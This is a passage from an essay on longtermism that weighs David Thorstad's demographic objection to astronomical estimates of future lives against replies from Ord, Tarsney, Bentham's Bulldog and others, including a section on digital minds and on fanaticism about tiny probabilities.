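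The pessimistic value of p matters even more. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which implies a p of at least 10⁻⁷ for a million dollars. With that value, the people on Earth alone would make L better than N at any annual risk below 6%. Thorstad's pause would then make no difference to the choice. Tarsney warns against taking such estimates too seriously, but they show how much the break-even risk depends on his deliberately low p.

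### Tarsney's own conclusion

Because r is uncertain, Tarsney averages the expected value of L over the possible values of r. The lowest values dominate this average because the payoff grows steeply as r falls. He proposes minimum probabilities that he thinks a reasonable person should accept, including a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity eventually settles the stars if it survives the next millennium, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that, if it does settle them, r is no more than one in a million per year. Together these make L worth at least 47 times as much as N, assuming that human settlers live at ordinary densities and spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

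Thorstad's slower frontier would reverse that result. At 0.005 of light speed, the same two probabilities make L worth only about 0.04 times as much as N. Uncertainty can still make L worth more than N, but only with higher probabilities or lower risks. A joint chance of about one in 41,000 that humanity settles the stars and that r is one in a million would be enough. If r were one in ten million, the original joint chance of one in a million would make L worth about 200 times as much as N.

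Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but he is uneasy that it may depend on tiny chances of vast payoffs. Even before any assumptions about space settlement, spending a million dollars has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing extinction. Most of the expected value may then depend on further unlikely conditions, such as very low risk and very fast settlement. He estimates that, on some reasonable views, L's advantage comes from outcomes with a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many philosophers call it fanatical to let such small probabilities decide what to do.

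How fanatical the choice is depends on the probabilities. If p is 10⁻⁷, and settlement, low risk and the other favourable assumptions are each more likely than not, Tarsney thinks one might have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻⁸ or more for N to be the better choice. He leaves open whether either figure is small enough to justify abandoning expected value.

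## Replies from uncertainty and from digital minds

Most of Thorstad's critics start from the premise that the size of the future population is as uncertain as the risk of extinction. They grant that the population may well shrink permanently, but argue that a small chance of a huge population can add more to the expected value than a large chance of a small population.

### Carrying capacity as a rough proxy

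Toby Ord made this reply in comments on Thorstad's Effective Altruism Forum post about the working paper. He concedes that carrying capacity is probably a poor guide to population in many situations, but thinks it is still probably better than extrapolating current growth trends for millions of years. He calls it a simple, defensible rough model. Longtermists also give separate estimates for the Earth, the solar system and the galaxy, which Ord considers a fairly good check on how much the answer depends on scale. He agrees that they should add a case in which the population collapses permanently, but says this "won't change the EV [expected value] much". He sees no mistake in the longtermists' approach and finds Thorstad's own assumptions more misleading.

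The arithmetic supports him. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Geruso and Spears's trend continues and thirty billion people are still to be born, and a 10% chance that humanity fills the Earth for as long as Greaves and MacAskill assume. The expected number of future lives is

0.9 × (3 × 10¹⁰) + 0.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10¹³.

The 10% is an illustration, not taken from any forecast. For someone who is 90% sure of permanent decline, the expected number of future lives falls only from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹³, and the thirty billion lives expected under permanent decline contribute less than 0.3% of that total.

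Extinction risk reduces the number of lives much more. At a risk of 1% per century, a full Earth gives about 10¹² lives and the mixture gives about 1.3 × 10¹¹, nearly 800 times fewer than the original figure. Most of that drop comes from the risk, since the likely decline in population accounts for only a factor of eight.

In the working paper, Thorstad anticipates the reply. He notes that a recovery would not necessarily fill the planet, and he argues that uncertainty about population matters even if it removes only a few orders of magnitude, because it is one part of a broader challenge.

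Thorstad does not say how likely he thinks a large population is. He explained in a forum comment that he leaves personal probabilities out of his academic papers because the papers do not give adequate grounds for them, and that he would rather let readers judge. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, finds it striking that academic critics of longtermism do not adequately consider uncertainty about their models. This complaint has some merit here, because the size of the loss depends almost entirely on the probability of a large future, which the evidence on birth rates does not establish.

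### A one per cent chance of 10⁵² lives

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the same reply with far larger numbers. He starts from Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. He doubts that humanity will try to create as many people as possible, but if there is a 1% chance that it will, Thorstad's point about population reduces the expected number by only two orders of magnitude, to 10⁵⁰. He says the argument for preventing extinction fails only if the probability of a large future falls in proportion to its size, and that any doubt about whether it does leaves an enormous expected value.

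The table shows how low the probability of each large future would have to be for it to add only as much to the expected value as the thirty billion births that current trends imply.

| Large future | Lives | Probability at which it adds 3 × 10¹⁰ lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Earth | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Full solar system | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Full Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10⁵² | 3 × 10⁻⁴² |

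Bentham's Bulldog is right that about one generation of low fertility in 27 countries cannot justify even the first of these probabilities, about one in 3,300.

His starting figure is less secure. Bostrom reached 10⁵² by counting minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe, so the 1% depends on much more than people's willingness to have children. Such minds must be possible and have lives worth living, someone must want to make them in vast numbers, and civilisation must last long enough to do it. Falling birth rates are weak evidence against that future, but believing in that future also requires some evidence for it.

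### Whether longtermists run out of zeros

Thorstad answered the reply from uncertainty in a 2025 interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical. He calls his strategy "shedding zeros". Longtermists often say their projects are ten or fifteen orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, and he tries to remove those orders of magnitude a few at a time. Whenever he presents a paper, someone in the audience points out that they could accept his argument and still be a longtermist. Their estimate might lose eight orders of magnitude because of demography, or nine because the time of perils may never end. Thorstad grants that the case for longtermism may withstand each loss alone, but doubts that it can withstand all of them together.

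Together, his two examples lower the estimate by seventeen orders of magnitude. That reduces 10⁵² lives to 10³⁵, which barely weakens the case for longtermism. But it reduces 10²⁴, which Thorstad says Greaves and MacAskill regard as the lowest reasonable estimate, to ten million.

Bentham's Bulldog does combine several reductions. In one example, he starts with an estimate of 10³⁰ future people, gives it a 1% chance of being right, and subtracts two orders of magnitude for each of two of Thorstad's objections. Preventing extinction would still add 10²⁴ lives, and lowering the risk by one in a billion would add 10¹⁵. He therefore meets the demand that longtermists apply all the reductions at once, although he chose their sizes himself.

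Thorstad also multiplies the losses together, which is correct only if the chance of a large population and the chance of low extinction risk are independent. He does not defend this assumption in the interview. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. If long-term safety and a full Earth each have a 10% probability, and extinction risk stays at 1% per century wherever safety is not achieved, the expected number of future lives depends on how the two are related. It is about 1.1 × 10¹² if they are independent, about 10¹³ if they always occur together, and 1.3 × 10¹¹ if they never do. The largest total is about eighty times the smallest.

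There are reasons to expect a large population and a low risk of extinction to go together. Settling other worlds would make room for more people and protect them from local disasters, and Geruso and Spears expect a small population to be more vulnerable than a large one. But Ord attributes today's high risk to powerful technology, and a civilisation able to fill the solar system would have much more of that technology.

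The corrections also overlap, because both mostly remove people from the distant future. Starting from 10¹⁴ lives, a risk of 1% per century alone divides the total by about 100, and a shrinking population alone divides it by about 3,300, leaving about thirty billion. Adding the 1% risk to the shrinking population leaves nearly all of those thirty billion, because most of them would be born in the next two or three centuries, while the cumulative risk is still small. Dividing by both factors would leave only 300 million lives, because it would subtract many of the same people twice.

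Thorstad argues that if longtermists have missed three important factors, they have probably missed others. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, points out that some of these other omissions could make the estimates too low, and that Thorstad has probably not searched as hard for omissions of that kind.

### If only thirty billion lives are at stake

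However much the estimates of large futures shrink, the thirty billion births remain. If those were the only future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 300 million of them. Saving that many people would cost $1.5 trillion at GiveWell's 2021 figure of $5,000 per life, or $900 billion at the $3,000 that Tarsney uses. No charity could save 300 million people at those prices, since malaria kills well under a million people a year, but the totals give a rough idea of what a percentage point is worth.

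This benefit is large but not astronomical. Ord similarly says that if background risk stays high, the benefit of avoiding a near-term catastrophe drops from "overwhelming" to just "large", and approaches the value of protecting people already alive. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves, in expectation, about 80 million of today's eight billion people, so the future lives outnumber them by less than four to one. Ord notes that some people think the danger to the living is reason enough to act.

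With so few lives at stake, whether reducing risk is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Thorstad's working paper discusses Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme, which would cost $250 billion and reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. Their highest estimate of that risk is 2% per century, so the programme would lower it by 0.02 percentage points. This would save an expected six million of the thirty billion lives, at about $42,000 each. That is a good price for a government that values a single year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, but a donor could save eight times as many people by spending the same money on bed nets.

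Other estimates of what it costs to reduce extinction risk give very different costs per life. Suppose the expected number of future lives is thirty billion. If a million dollars lowers the risk by 10⁻⁷, as Benjamin Todd's estimate implies, it adds 3,000 lives in expectation at about $330 each, which is fifteen times better than bed nets. With Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, each life costs about $1.7 billion. A longtermist who expects thirty billion lives therefore has to settle which estimate is right. The disagreement wouldn't matter to one who expects 10⁵² lives, because even Tarsney's estimate would then make adding a life far cheaper than saving one with bed nets.

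### Digital minds

We can infer very little from human fertility about minds that can be copied. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his estimates, but near the end of the working paper he grants that his objection might not apply to them. Longtermists usually stress that a region could support more digital minds than humans. Thorstad thinks it may be at least as important that a digital population programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than a human one to reach a meaningful share of its maximum size. Human populations fall short of carrying capacity because people don't want enough children, but whoever designs a digital mind can presumably influence what it wants.

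Digital minds could also multiply much faster than humans. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss mass-produced minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), and a forum commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, lists their speed and ease of creation among the paper's reasons for expecting them to outnumber people. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, so a digital population that doubled every year would need thirty years, if someone could build the computers fast enough. A human population growing at 1% a year would need about 2,100 years. The thousand-year pauses that Thorstad adds to Tarsney's model would be hard to justify for digital settlers who multiplied this quickly.

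In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Mathers that a very large population, even one near the maximum, is not vanishingly unlikely, because various people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group is clearly opposed. He saw no strong analogy between low fertility today and how civilisation will eventually use the resources of space. He also argued that low fertility is unstable, because selection will probably raise it again unless someone actively prevents this.

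The lack of opponents is weak evidence while the project is still remote. Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence, and people who might have to give up resources to such minds would have an obvious reason to object. Greenblatt's argument still supports his conclusion, which is only that the probability is not tiny.

Thorstad's distinction between feasible and likely populations also applies to digital minds. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to estimate how many there will be in the coming decades. He counts AI systems with observable traits, such as agency, personality and intelligence, that make them natural candidates for moral consideration. One of his methods predicts how widely people will adopt these systems for each of several uses, which resembles forecasting a likely population. The other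 starts from the production and efficiency of AI chips, whatever their use, and is closer to estimating how many systems the chips could run. Neither method can establish that the systems are conscious.

Even if vast digital populations were nearly certain, human extinction would not automatically be astronomically bad. If digital minds would thrive after humanity died out, extinction would not prevent their lives. They add to the value of human survival only to the extent that they need humans to create them, sustain them or improve their lives. Thorstad concludes that anyone who takes the value of digital minds seriously may want to concentrate on the development and safety of digital populations, even at the expense of future humans. He leaves readers to decide what to make of this uncomfortable conclusion.

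### Raising the population instead of protecting it

For human populations, Thorstad also suggests that if at most twenty or thirty billion people are still to be born but many more could be, raising that number may be orders of magnitude more important than protecting it from catastrophe. He notes that this depends on one's population ethics, since people who see no value in creating additional happy lives would have little reason to want a larger population.

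In the original mixture, with a 10% chance of 10¹⁴ lives, raising that chance by one percentage point adds 10¹² lives in expectation, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 10¹¹. The ratio is roughly one divided by the probability of the large future, so it would be a thousand if that probability were 0.1%. This supports Thorstad's suggestion, but only when the two changes are compared per percentage point. Governments have tried to raise birth rates with little lasting success, and raising the chance of a permanent recovery by one percentage point might cost far more than lowering the risk of extinction by the same amount.

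The suggestion also limits how far Thorstad can push his main objection. Raising the population is worth so much only if a very large future is achievable. Any real chance of such a future also adds to the value of survival, because people have to survive to reach it.

### Outcomes in the extreme tail

Ord thinks a better criticism would accept the estimates as roughly correct expected values and question whether expected values should decide the matter. An average can be accurate and still be far from what will probably happen. In the mixture without extinction risk, there is a 90% chance of thirty billion future lives, but the average is more than three hundred times that number. Ord calls the general worry "Pascallian", after Pascal's wager, in which the prize is so great that even a slight chance of winning it seems to settle what to do.

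The 10% chance in the mixture is too large to raise that worry by itself. Bentham's Bulldog goes much further, arguing that 10⁵² is an underestimate because advanced technology might create vastly more happy minds, or even infinitely many. If the probability of an infinite number is above zero, the expected number is infinite. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replied that this would make every option infinitely valuable, since whatever one does leaves some chance of an infinite future. Preventing extinction would then be no better than buying bed nets or doing nothing. Bentham's Bulldog needs a further rule for comparing infinite prospects, because they can't be ranked by the size of the numbers alone.

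Chappell is inclined to answer Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, by assigning the reward a negligible probability that falls in proportion to the reward's size. He finds the astronomical stakes of existential risk much more credible. That judgement is reasonable for a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy by means engineers can at least describe, but harder to accept for minds whose numbers grow exponentially with energy.

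Ord offers his criticism as an alternative to Thorstad's, but the two complement each other. Someone who refuses to stake everything on a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ still has to decide which futures are likely enough to count, and demography is directly relevant to that decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving thirty billion people, which is worth thirty lives in expectation, is also much easier to turn down than the same chance of saving 10⁵².
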